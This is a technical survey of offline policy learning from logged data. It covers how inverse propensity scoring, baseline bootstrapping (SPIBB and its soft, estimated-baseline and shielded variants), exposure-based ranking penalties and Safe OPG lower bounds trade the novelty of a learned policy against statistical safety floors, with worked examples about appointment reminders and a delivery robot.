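# Safety constraints and policy novelty when learning policies from logged data

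## What it means for a learned policy to be new and to be safe

Offline policy learning means building a decision rule from records of past decisions. A music service stores years of recommendations along with the plays that followed them, and a hospital stores treatment histories. An engineer can use those records to look for a better rule without testing unfinished rules on listeners or patients. In medicine, for example, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a partly trained program cannot be allowed to treat people, so old records may be the only way to learn a treatment rule.

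A learned policy must differ from the one it replaces to bring any gain, and it must be safe enough to deploy. Researchers define both "different" and "safe" in several ways, and a policy can meet one definition while failing another.

### Single decisions

The simplest setting is the contextual bandit. A system observes a context x (such as facts about a user), takes an action a and receives a reward r. A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of each action in each context. Its policy value V(π) is the average reward it would earn in use. The logging policy π₀ is the policy that chose the logged actions, and its support is the set of context-action pairs for which π₀(a|x) > 0.

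*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an action can fall outside the logging policy's support. A new action has zero probability in every context, usually because it did not exist when the logging policy went live. A deficient action has zero probability in at least one context. If a film service showed a horror film to students but never to pensioners, the logs contain some evidence about that film, but they contain none about a film released yesterday.

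Logs can yield the value of a policy that nobody has run. For example, suppose a clinic reminds patients of appointments and counts a reward of 1 when a patient confirms. Assume all patients are alike, so there is only one context. The logging policy texted 80% of the time and phoned 20% of the time. It never used app notifications, which the clinic has since become able to send. Of 1,000 logged reminders, 800 were texts, with 240 confirmations, and 200 were calls, with 120 confirmations. The logging policy's value is therefore about 0.36.

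Would it be better to phone 80% of the time and text 20%? The importance weight of a logged action is the new policy's probability of that action divided by the logging policy's. Each call gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each text a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying every logged reward by its weight and averaging gives (240 × 0.25 + 120 × 4)/1,000 = 0.54. In general the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ

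and the method goes by the name inverse propensity scoring. It is right on average as long as the logging policy gives some probability to everything the new policy might do.

Suppose a policy texts 20% of the time, phones 30% and uses the app for the remaining 50%. The weights are 0.25 for texts and 1.5 for calls, and the estimate is 0.24. This estimate is not evidence about how well the app works, because the logs contain no app notifications. The sum has no term for them, which has the same effect as assuming that every notification earns zero. The true value is 0.24 plus half the app's unknown confirmation rate, so it lies anywhere from 0.24 to 0.74. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that in general the estimate misses exactly the expected reward on unsupported actions, and that even unlimited data does not shrink this error.

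The hidden zero makes the estimates conservative here only because zero is the worst possible reward. Suppose the clinic had recorded 0 for a confirmation and −1 for a failure. The mostly-calls policy would then score −0.46 and the half-app policy −0.26, which would reverse their ranking. A policy that used only the app would score 0, the highest possible score. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in their experiments from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, plain reweighting did much worse on the same task.

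An engineer can use the logs to measure how much probability a policy puts on actions missing from them, but not what rewards those actions would earn. The half-app policy's weights average 0.5 over the 1,000 records instead of 1, and the shortfall is the probability the policy puts on the app. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in expectation for any policy. Estimating the missing rewards requires an outside assumption, such as a model that predicts rewards from features of the action, and any error in those predictions passes into the estimate.

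### Chains of decisions

In many systems, each decision changes the situation in which the next one is made. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, a probability T(s′|s,a) of each next state, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory is one run of states and actions, and the policy value becomes the expected total discounted reward over a trajectory, V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)].

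Reweighting still works in principle, but the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights at every step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each of ten logged actions, that trajectory gets a weight of 1,024. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2023) lists this exponential growth among the main problems of reweighting.

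A new policy also visits new states. Levine and colleagues illustrate how this can lead to mistakes even when a learner has the unusual advantage of being given the best action for every logged state. If the learner errs at a rate ε on states like those in the log, the best available bound on its mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the learner can instead collect states by running its own policy, and is given the best action for those, the bound grows with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bounds are roughly 10 and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor.

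Many methods for sequences avoid the product of weights by learning an action-value function Q(s,a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves Q(s,a) toward the logged reward plus the estimated value of the new policy's next action. That action may be out-of-distribution, meaning that it is rare or absent in the logs for that state. Its estimated value then has little or no data behind it, but is still used to update the value of the logged action before it. Repeated updates spread the error to earlier steps in the sequence.

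### What counts as new

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) defines novelty as the share of a policy's choices that are new actions. By this measure, the clinic's half-app policy has a novelty of 0.5, while the mostly-calls policy has a novelty of zero even though it reverses the clinic's habits.

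Distance from the logging policy measures that kind of change. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is the smallest share of decisions that would have to change. It is 0.6 for both the mostly-calls policy and the half-app policy, although the logs support an estimate for the first and have no data on half of the second's decisions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is finite for the mostly-calls policy and infinite for any policy that uses the app at all. So the choice of distance can determine whether a learned policy may take new actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arranges offline methods on a similar scale, from exact copying of the logging policy to unrestricted reinforcement learning.

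Novelty can also mean difference among several learned policies, which matters when someone wants a repertoire, such as several ways for a robot to do a task. The logs may already contain this kind of variety. For example, a texts-only policy and a calls-only policy differ as much as two policies can, yet both stay within the logging policy's support. Choosing between them at random in the ratio 80 to 20 reproduces the logging policy exactly.

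People want different kinds of novelty for different reasons. The most basic reason, according to Levine and colleagues, is that a policy can improve on the logged behavior only by acting differently, and it has more to gain when that behavior is worse. Recommender systems also constantly receive new items. Kiyohara and colleagues argue that showing these items keeps users interested over the long run, gives the items a fair chance of exposure, and produces better logs for the next round of learning.

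### What counts as safe

A safety floor is the lowest acceptable policy value. Engineers often set it relative to the logging policy's value; Kiyohara and colleagues use 95% of that value in one of their experiments. For the clinic, that floor is 0.342. Since nobody knows the true value of an untested policy, a careful safety constraint requires that the policy's value be at least the floor with a stated probability.

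A cost limit caps a harm signal that the system records separately from reward. Suppose one phone call in ten leads to a complaint and texts lead to none. The clinic might accept at most 5 complaints per 100 reminders, no matter how many patients confirm.

Safety can also mean staying close to trusted behavior, for instance within a total variation distance of 0.3 of what the staff have always done. If we take the logged rates as exact, the clinic's options compare as follows.

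| Policy (text / call / app, in %) | Value | Share of new actions | Distance from logging policy | Complaints per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy (80 / 20 / 0) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mostly calls (20 / 80 / 0) | 0.54 | 0 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Half app (20 / 30 / 50) | 0.24 to 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 to 53 |
| Texts only (100 / 0 / 0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The mostly-calls policy is well above the floor, but it exceeds the cost limit and differs too much from the old routine. The texts-only policy is close to the old routine and draws no complaints, but it falls below the floor. For the half-app policy, we know only its distance from the old routine.

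Staying close to the old policy does guarantee a minimum value, because with rewards between 0 and 1, changing a share d of the decisions cannot lower the value by more than d. But this guarantee is restrictive. A clinic that relied on closeness alone to stay above 0.342 could change fewer than 2 reminders in 100. And if the old routine was harmful, staying close to it preserves the harm.

### Why the two aims conflict

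Any method that considers an unlogged action has to assign it some value, and setting that value too high or too low can lead to a worse policy. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) show in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* how badly a method can fail when it takes logged averages at face value. They imagine 1,000 actions. One succeeds 99% of the time and appears in the logs 10,000 times. The other 999 each succeed 1% of the time and appear once. At least one of the bad actions almost certainly succeeded on its only try and so has a perfect record, while the good action has some failures. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost always pick a bad one, despite ample data on the good one.

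The example shows an asymmetry between underestimating and overestimating options, which Buckman and colleagues turn into a bound on how much a decision-maker loses by relying on estimates. Underestimating an option does little harm as long as some other good option has a reasonably accurate estimate, but overestimating a single option can be enough to cause a bad choice, because picking the highest estimate favors overestimated options. They propose a pessimistic rule that computes a high-confidence lower bound on the value of each option and chooses the option with the highest bound. In the example, this rule almost always finds the good action.

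Pessimistic methods can also fail, because their lower bound for an action with no data is the lowest possible reward. A pessimistic clinic would phone everybody, for an expected reward of 0.60, and never use the app. When there is little data on any alternative, a sufficiently pessimistic method keeps the old policy. Buckman and colleagues analyze a family of methods that penalize distance from the logged behavior, and with a strong enough penalty these methods become identical to imitation.

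A floor is less strict than pessimistic maximization. Suppose the clinic drops texts, phones 57% of patients and sends the other 43% an app notification. Even if the app never produces one confirmation, the value is 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.342, exactly the floor. Making better use of the logged actions therefore leaves room for a large amount of experimentation. But using that room does not raise a pessimistic estimate, so a method that maximizes one will not try the app unless somebody adds novelty to the objective.

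Most offline methods add caution through policy constraints, pessimistic value estimates or both. Methods with a policy constraint maximize estimated value subject to a limit on the distance from the logging policy. Prudencio and colleagues distinguish limits on the whole distribution from limits on the support alone. In the clinic, a total variation limit of 0.3 would let calls rise from 20% to 50%, for a value of 0.45. A support limit would let the policy choose calls every time, for a value of 0.60, but would rule out the app. Pessimistic methods leave the policy unconstrained but lower the estimated value of actions with little logged data, either with a penalty during training or by subtracting a measure of uncertainty.

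The strength of the constraint matters a great deal. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policy constraints as the most direct and widely adopted approach, but one that depends on proper scaling to be effective. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) took a standard method that trades estimated value against distance from logged actions, and loosened the constraint step by step on nine simulated locomotion tasks. The average score was 66.6 at tight settings, 41.9 at intermediate ones and 19.3 at the loosest. When they divided the same nominal allowance among four successive policies, each penalized for leaving the one before it, the scores were 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4. Penalizing distance from the previous policy may not be what raised the scores, since a control that kept later policies tied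 to the first one did about equally well on average. Still, how a method uses its allowance evidently matters, as well as how large the allowance is.

Sachdeva and colleagues offer a justification for assuming the worst about unlogged actions: designers tend to give zero probability to actions they expect to do badly, so an action's absence from the logs is weak evidence against it. This argument is plausible for deficient actions but weak for new ones, which are absent because nobody could have chosen them. Even for deficient actions, heavy caution reduced performance in their experiments on an image-classification dataset and a credit-card dataset. Banning unsupported actions outright performed poorly, and assuming the lowest reward for them was usually somewhat better. Capping the total probability that a policy may put on them was among the best methods on both datasets.

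Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call conservatism the dominant design principle of the field and argue that it treats uncertainty as evidence of poor value. A policy that gives an action almost no probability will rarely collect the experience that could show the action is good. Their argument applies to policies that keep learning after deployment, and they accept that some conservatism may remain necessary. The case for caution is much stronger for a policy that can't correct itself after deployment.

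### Four properties of the logs

The severity of the conflict depends on the data, starting with the quality of the logging policy. The clinic's old rule earned 0.36 while one of its own actions earned 0.60, so a new policy could improve substantially without leaving the support of the data. If the clinic had always phoned, any further gain would have had to come from the app, and a floor tied to the old rule's value would have been higher. Quality also affects how well imitation works. Buckman and colleagues point out that adding many random records to a few expert ones degrades imitation, whereas a method that tracks uncertainty can still recover the expert's behavior.

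Randomness in the logging policy makes comparison possible. When calls make up 20% of the logs, the standard error of the 0.54 estimate is about 0.04. If the clinic had phoned only 2% of the time, each call would have a weight of 40 and the standard error would be about 0.14. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) states that existing methods cannot evaluate untried options when the logging policy is fully deterministic or the actions are new. A logging policy's quality and randomness are hard to vary separately in simulations. Kiyohara and colleagues control their logging policy with one temperature setting, and adjusting it to favor better choices also makes the policy nearly deterministic.

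Coverage describes which situations and actions the logs include. A policy can choose very randomly between two actions and never take a third, so its logs would not cover the third. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a pessimistic method needs coverage only of the states and actions that the target policy would reach, not of the whole space. This helps when the logs cover the good policy, but it does not help with actions missing from the logs.

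Size comes last because more data can only make estimates more precise where the other properties already make estimation possible. Four times as many reminders would halve the standard error on the mostly-calls policy, but even a million more texts and calls would provide no information about the app's confirmation rate.

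## Baseline bootstrapping: keeping the old behavior where data are thin

Even a large log may hold few records of some actions. One cautious response is to change the old policy only where records are plentiful and copy it everywhere else. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, turned this idea into SPIBB, an algorithm for sequences of decisions. They call the logging policy the baseline and use "bootstrapping" to mean falling back on it. They intend the method for systems where a bad update stays in force for a long time, such as software on many separate devices, or crop management, where results can take years to appear.

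### The guarantee and the update rule

The safety constraint is a floor just below the baseline's value. For a slack ζ and a failure probability δ, the learned policy π must satisfy

Pr( V(π) ≥ V(π₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

SPIBB first builds a model of the environment from the logs, using the average reward and the observed next states for each state-action pair. An unconstrained learner would compute the best policy for this model, and could choose an action whose logged rewards were high by luck, as in the example of the 1,000 actions. SPIBB therefore sets a threshold N, and any pair with fewer than N visits in the logs keeps its baseline probability exactly. In each state, the algorithm gives the total baseline probability of the remaining actions to the one with the highest estimated value. It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

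Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where its old policy turns left half the time, goes straight on 30% of the time and turns right 20% of the time. A storage fault has destroyed most of the records of right turns. With a threshold of 10, one update looks like this:

| Action | Baseline probability | Logged visits | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 100 | 1.0 | 0 |
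| Straight on | 0.3 | 40 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0.2 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

An unconstrained learner would turn right every time because that action has the best estimated value. With baseline bootstrapping, three visits are too few to rely on that estimate, so the probability of turning right stays at the baseline's 0.2. The other 0.8 all goes to driving straight on.

If the other two estimates are correct but right turns are really worth 0, the baseline earns 0.92 at this junction, SPIBB earns 1.12 and the unconstrained learner earns nothing. If right turns are instead worth 3.0, the baseline earns 1.52 and SPIBB earns 1.72. SPIBB gains 0.2 in both cases because it turns right exactly as often as the baseline does, so the unknown value cancels out of the comparison. For the same reason, it misses most of the available gain in the second case.

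In the proof, Laroche and colleagues extend this cancellation to whole sequences by treating the stretches where the policy copies the baseline as part of the environment. A decision then consists of one well-logged action followed by whatever the baseline does until the next well-logged choice. The guarantee assumes that the baseline collected the data, because otherwise the logs would not contain fair samples of those stretches. The algorithm also requires the baseline's action probabilities.

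A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rarely logged action but never raise it. If the estimate for right turns had been 0.5, the variant would have dropped them, while the main algorithm would have kept them at 0.2. The variant has no guarantee, yet it did better in most of the experiments. A competent baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so dropping an action it rarely takes is usually right.

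### New routes without new actions

SPIBB can produce a policy that differs greatly from the baseline. The update at the junction changes half of the robot's decisions there, a total variation distance of 0.5. Combined with similar changes at other junctions, it can produce routes that the old policy almost never completed.

SPIBB cannot introduce new actions. If the baseline never takes an action in some state, that action's count there is zero, which is below any threshold, so SPIBB keeps its probability at zero. The share of new actions is therefore zero no matter how much data there is. In the appointment clinic, SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would phone everyone, as pessimism would.

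The threshold can also block changes among familiar actions. If the clinic set it at 500, its 200 logged calls would be too few, so calls would stay at 20% and texts would keep the other 80%. SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there meet the threshold, so it can change little when the baseline is nearly deterministic.

### Why the threshold became a tuning knob

Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result for the case where every state-action pair is well logged. The best policy in the estimated model is then within the slack of the true optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every pair has at least

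N = [8 V²ₘₐₓ / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

visits. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible value. Take a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum value of 1, a slack of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05. The formula gives about 8.2 million visits per pair, or at least 820 million logged steps in total.

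SPIBB relaxes this requirement because only the pairs it changes have to reach the threshold. But the constant in its theorem is four times larger, so for the same slack the threshold would be about 33 million visits, or somewhat lower if the model predicts an improvement.

The experiments use thresholds such as 5, 10 or 20. With a threshold of 20 in the same small problem, the theorem gives a slack of about 128, although no policy's value can exceed 1, so the guarantee is true but rules nothing out. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, describe the usual practice of picking the threshold by hand and then computing how large a loss it allows. Even with a tighter recent bound and a threshold of 200, they calculate an allowed loss of about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task.

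The case for SPIBB at practical thresholds rests mostly on experiments. In a simulator, researchers can try several thresholds and check the true value of each resulting policy. Someone with only a log can't do this, so it is important that the method tolerate a poorly chosen threshold.

### Results by dataset size and baseline quality

Laroche and colleagues first used a five-by-five grid in which a move goes in the requested direction 75% of the time. The baseline's value was 0.4 and the best possible value was 0.6. They generated logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained a policy on each log with every method, and repeated this 100,000 times. They report the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1%.

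Unconstrained learning improved on the baseline on average but fell well short of the optimum. Its worst runs were very bad, sometimes even with very large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log still contained them only once or twice. SPIBB's worst runs generally matched or beat the baseline. They fell slightly below it only when the main algorithm had a low threshold and just 10 trajectories. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe and came close to the optimum on large logs.

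SPIBB was also less sensitive to its setting than a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely logged pairs. With the penalty set to 0.003, that method's mean performance was excellent, but some runs on small logs failed badly. At 0.002 it behaved much like unconstrained learning, and at 0.004 its policies avoided the area around the goal.

When a uniformly random policy produced the logs, unconstrained learning became safe from 100 trajectories onward, because every action appeared regularly. SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was not fully safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were 20 trajectories or fewer.

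Laroche and colleagues generated random environments with 50 states and varied the baseline's performance from 10% to 90% of the way between random and optimal. With the 10% baseline, unconstrained learning and the reward penalty did best on both average value and safety. SPIBB was too conservative on small logs but did as well on larger ones. With the 90% baseline, only SPIBB kept its worst runs acceptable. Some of those runs still fell below the baseline, but a drop of half the baseline's distance from the optimum only takes a policy from 90% to 85%. Copying the baseline is most useful when the baseline is good and the log is small.

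In larger problems, the same state rarely recurs, so exact counts are useless. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, in which a logged action counts partially toward nearby states. They trained neural networks on 10,000 to 30,000 logged steps. Unconstrained networks did worse than the baseline on average, and their worst tenth of runs got the lowest possible score. A threshold of 1 raised the mean above the baseline's, but raising the worst tenth above the baseline's mean took a threshold of 8.

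### A budget instead of a cutoff

A hard threshold treats nine visits like none and ten visits like ten thousand. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with an error budget ε for each state:

Σₐ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε

The error e(s,a) shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so changing the probability of a rarely logged action uses more of the budget.

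If we leave out the constants and take the error to be one over the square root of the count, the errors at the robot's junction are 0.10 for left, 0.16 for straight on and 0.58 for right. With an error budget of 0.1, the best change is to move about 0.15 of probability from left to right, which raises the probability of a right turn from 0.20 to 0.35. If right turns really are worth 3.0, the robot earns about 1.82, more than SPIBB's 1.72. If they are worth 0, it earns 0.77, less than the baseline's 0.92. The soft rule therefore allows a limited risk that the hard rule forbids, but it still excludes actions with no visits, because their error is infinite.

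The guarantees also hold under narrower conditions. The simplest one limits the loss to εVₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), but it requires the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline in every state, according to the baseline's estimated values. A single round of policy improvement ensures this. Repeated rounds need an extra assumption about how uncertainty spreads from one state to the next, and their bound grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ).

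The repeated version still did better in experiments. Nadjahi and colleagues found that an approximate form of their method beat SPIBB on both the mean and the worst runs in the random environments with a 90% baseline. In the worst 0.1% of runs, it became slightly unsafe only with that strong baseline and fewer than 20 trajectories. The single-round version was no safer and did not reach the optimum on larger logs.

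### When nobody wrote the baseline down

A hospital may have records of what its doctors did but no formula for how they decided. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from the logs. They set each action's probability in a state to the share of visits to that state on which it was chosen. In a state with no records, they give every action the same probability, so the estimated baseline can take actions there that the real one never takes.

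Their guarantee adds a second slack for errors in the estimated baseline. This slack shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, but no choice of threshold can reduce it. For the same small problem, with a maximum reward of 1 and a further 0.05 for the probability term, bringing the added slack down to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories.

Simão and colleagues tested the idea on the helicopter task with 1,000 logs of each size. The baseline scored 2.27 on average. The estimated baseline in the table is a neural network trained to imitate the logged actions.

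| Method | Runs beating the baseline, 3,000 steps | Average score, 3,000 steps | Runs beating the baseline, 10,000 steps | Average score, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft version, known baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Soft version, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
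| Reward penalty | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Unconstrained network | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

If the constraint is to beat the baseline's average score, replacing the true baseline with an estimate raises SPIBB's violation rate from about 7% to 42% with 3,000 logged steps, but only from about 1% to 3% with 10,000. The estimate, an imitation network, scored only 1.47 with the smaller logs and 1.88 with the larger ones, so both methods improved considerably on a poor copy of the baseline. With 10,000 steps, the reward penalty has a higher average score than SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but it fails to beat the true baseline in about one run in eight.

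### Sharing evidence between states

Engineers sometimes know that several state-action pairs have the same outcome probabilities without knowing what those probabilities are. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. Engelen and colleagues pool the counts of all such pairs, so ten visits to each of 20 pairs count as 200 visits to every one of them.

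They also remove any action whose best possible result is worse than another action's worst possible result, which requires no data. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a grid task and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of about 100 in the taxi task and in a version of Pac-Man.

The drawback of pooling is that one bad estimate affects many states. In the taxi task, a resource-gathering task and rock-paper-scissors, some runs fell below the baseline, and the drops were worse with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem, and pooling still needed less data.

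Pooling also lets SPIBB give probability to an action that the baseline never takes in a given state, if records from elsewhere bring that action above the threshold. The same would hold for an entirely new action if its outcomes were known to follow the same probabilities as those of a familiar one. The evidence for such an action depends on the assumed similarity, so if that assumption is wrong, SPIBB could adopt an untested action that appears to have ample data.

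### When the baseline is not safe

Copying the baseline also copies any dangerous actions it takes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) drops the assumption that the baseline is safe. It adds a shield, which removes risky actions before the learner chooses among the rest. The method instead requires knowing which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

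The shielding method uses the logs to put an interval around the probability of each transition on the map. For every action, it computes the chance of reaching a target before an unsafe state, assuming the least favorable probabilities within the intervals and the safest behavior afterward. The shield removes an action if the resulting risk reaches a set limit. It divides the baseline probability of the removed actions equally among those that remain, and SPIBB then runs with this shielded baseline.

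The equal division can increase the use of poorly logged actions. If the shield removed left turns at the robot's junction and allowed the rest, the probability of right turns would rise from 0.20 to 0.45, despite only three logged visits. An action that the baseline never takes can also gain probability this way if the map shows that it is safe enough. The improvement guarantee therefore compares the learned policy with the shielded baseline, and the original baseline might earn more.

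The safety guarantee also has a gap, because it limits each action's risk from the current state onward and does not count risks already taken. With a 20% limit, a policy could take ten actions that each carry a new 10% risk. Every action would meet the limit, but the policy would reach an unsafe state about 65% of the time. If no action in a state meets the limit, the implementation keeps those that come closest.

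Galesloot and colleagues tested SPIBB and a second method that penalizes uncertain values, each with and without the shield, on four benchmarks. They estimated the baseline from the logs and ran 1,000 trials at each dataset size. The shielded versions did better on small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of trials. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded results generally converged.

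The clearest gain came in Pac-Man, the largest benchmark, with about 118,000 states. At every dataset size, the worst 1% of shielded trials scored higher than the average unshielded trial. On Frozen Lake, an eight-by-eight grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies almost never scored below zero, whereas unshielded policies trained on little data missed the goal and took unsafe actions. Shielded policies also missed the goal when data were scarce, but they scored just above zero because they stayed out of the holes.

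In Wet Chicken, where a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall, the average for shielded policies stayed above zero and the worst trials improved. Each random environment contained five traps, and many actions risked eventually leading to one. Shielded policies started slightly below zero there, which was still better than unshielded policies.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the logs. On Frozen Lake, the interval around a transition probability spans 0 to 1 after three visits, and it still extends about 0.22 to either side after 100. With the smallest datasets, the shield must therefore depend mainly on the map and the list of holes. An engineer who has that information should use it, but the results don't show that a small log is enough to identify danger without it.

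The risk limit also needs tuning. Galesloot and colleagues chose values suited to small datasets and kept them fixed. In some benchmarks, more data narrowed the intervals and allowed more actions, and the shielded baseline then performed worse.

### Rankings that stay close in exposure

Visit counts help little in a search engine, where each action is a whole ranked list. There are about 1.86 million ways to fill five places from 20 documents, so most lists never appear in the logs. In *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) instead compare rankings by exposure, which is the probability that a user looks at each document.

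Dividing each document's exposure by the total gives a distribution, ρ for the new policy and ρ₀ for the logging policy. The distance between them is

D = Σ_d ρ₀(d) [ρ(d)/ρ₀(d)]²

averaged over queries. It equals 1 when the two distributions match. In the experiments, the chance that a user looks at position k is 1/k² for the first five positions. Swapping the documents in fourth and fifth place gives a distance of 1.01, while swapping first and fifth gives about 17.4. A distance based on exact lists would treat both swaps as completely different from the original.

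Gupta and colleagues train the new policy to maximize a high-confidence lower bound on its expected number of clicks. They estimate the policy's clicks by reweighting logged clicks, then subtract a penalty of √[(Z/n)·((1 − δ)/δ)·D], where n is the number of logged interactions and Z is the total exposure in a list, about 1.46 in this case.

With a failure probability of 0.05 and 400 interactions, swapping first and fifth place adds 0.84 to the penalty, which is more than the expected number of clicks on any list in these experiments. After 40 million interactions, the same swap adds less than 0.003. So the ranking stays near the logging policy at first and can move away from it as clicks accumulate, without anyone setting a visit threshold.

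The experiments used three public ranking datasets with simulated clicks. The scores below measure ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1. In each pair, the first score is for plain reweighting by exposure and the second is for reweighting with the penalty.

| Dataset | Logging policy's score | Scores after 400 interactions | Scores after 40 million | Interactions needed to match the logging policy |
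|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Webscope | 0.677 | 0.659 / 0.677 | 0.723 / 0.723 | 1,100 / 125 |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 0.435 | 0.389 / 0.434 | 0.474 / 0.473 | 10,000 / 350 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 / 0.635 | 0.696 / 0.695 | 11,000 / 400 |

The penalty prevented nearly all of the early loss and barely reduced later performance. Some loss remained because Gupta and colleagues also had to estimate the logging policy's exposure from the logs. A similar penalty based on exact lists lowered the score after 400 interactions to 0.617 on Yahoo! and 0.449 on Istella.

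The proof of the statistical guarantee covers only a policy fixed in advance. Training searches many policies and may favor one whose estimate is too high by chance, so the guarantee may not hold for the policy it selects. The learned policy also cannot show documents the logging policy never shows, because this distance, like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite for any policy that does.

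The guarantee also assumes that a user's chance of looking at a document depends only on its position. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, notes that such guarantees fail when users behave differently from the assumed model. Gupta introduces proximal ranking policy optimization, whose safety guarantee requires no assumptions about how users click.

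## Safe OPG: one recommender policy above a statistical floor

Most of the methods above keep a policy safe by limiting how far it moves from the old one. An engineer can instead let the policy move freely, compute a high-confidence lower bound on its value, and deploy it only if the bound is above the floor. Kiyohara and colleagues use this approach to train a recommender that may also choose new items. Their first method, Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient (Safe OPG), produces one policy from one log. Its lower bound and the idea of testing a policy on separate data come from older work with applications in online advertising.

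### A lower bound for very uneven weights

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied how confident a company could be in a new policy before running it. Their estimates are averages of reweighted logged rewards, and a single term in the average can be enormous. In a simulated task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, 100,000 logged runs gave an average of 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest term was about 316, and the largest possible term was about 2.5 billion. Many standard bounds depend on the largest possible term, so one of them, Hoeffding's inequality, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000.

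Their solution is to clip large terms at a threshold. Clipping can only lower the expected average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the policy's true value. In the car task, the best threshold was around 100, and the 95% lower bound rose to 0.154.

For single decisions, the bound in Safe OPG is

V̂₋(π) = z̄ − √[2 ln(2/δ) · Var(z) / (n − 1)] − 7 z_max ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

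Each zᵢ is a logged reward times its importance weight, with any weight above a threshold τ replaced by τ. The first term, z̄, is the average of the n products. The second is a margin for sampling noise, which depends on the variance of the products and shrinks with the square root of n. The third is a margin for the chance that the sample variance underestimates the true variance. It depends on z_max, the largest value zᵢ can take, and shrinks with n. Raising τ increases the first term but also enlarges the two margins. Thomas and colleagues choose τ using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest, because tuning τ on the same records would bias the bound.

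In the appointment clinic example, the policy that phones 80% of patients has a largest weight of 4, so a threshold of 4 clips nothing. With 1,000 records and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound is about 0.395 (roughly 0.54 − 0.11 − 0.03). That is above the floor of 0.342, so the clinic could switch to this policy. If the old policy had phoned only 2% of the time, the large weights on calls would lower the unclipped bound to −0.18. The best threshold would raise it only to about 0.05, far below the floor, which would then be 0.29.

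When the log is small, even the old policy can fail the safety test. The clinic's original rule has an estimated value of 0.36 but a lower bound of 0.31, so it would fail a test that requires the lower bound to reach 95% of the rule's own value. It would need about 6,200 records to pass.

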